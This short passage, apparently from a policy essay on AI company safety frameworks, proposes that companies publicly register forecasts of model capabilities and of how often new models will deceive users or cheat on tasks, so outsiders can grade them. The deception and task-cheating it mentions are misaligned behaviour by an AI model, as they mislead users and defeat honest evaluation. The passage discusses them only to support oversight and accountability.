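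Companies could use their frameworks to build a record of forecasts that would make their safety claims more credible. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before training large models. If companies also registered how often they expected each new model to deceive users or cheat on tasks, outsiders could directly grade their forecasts of behaviour.
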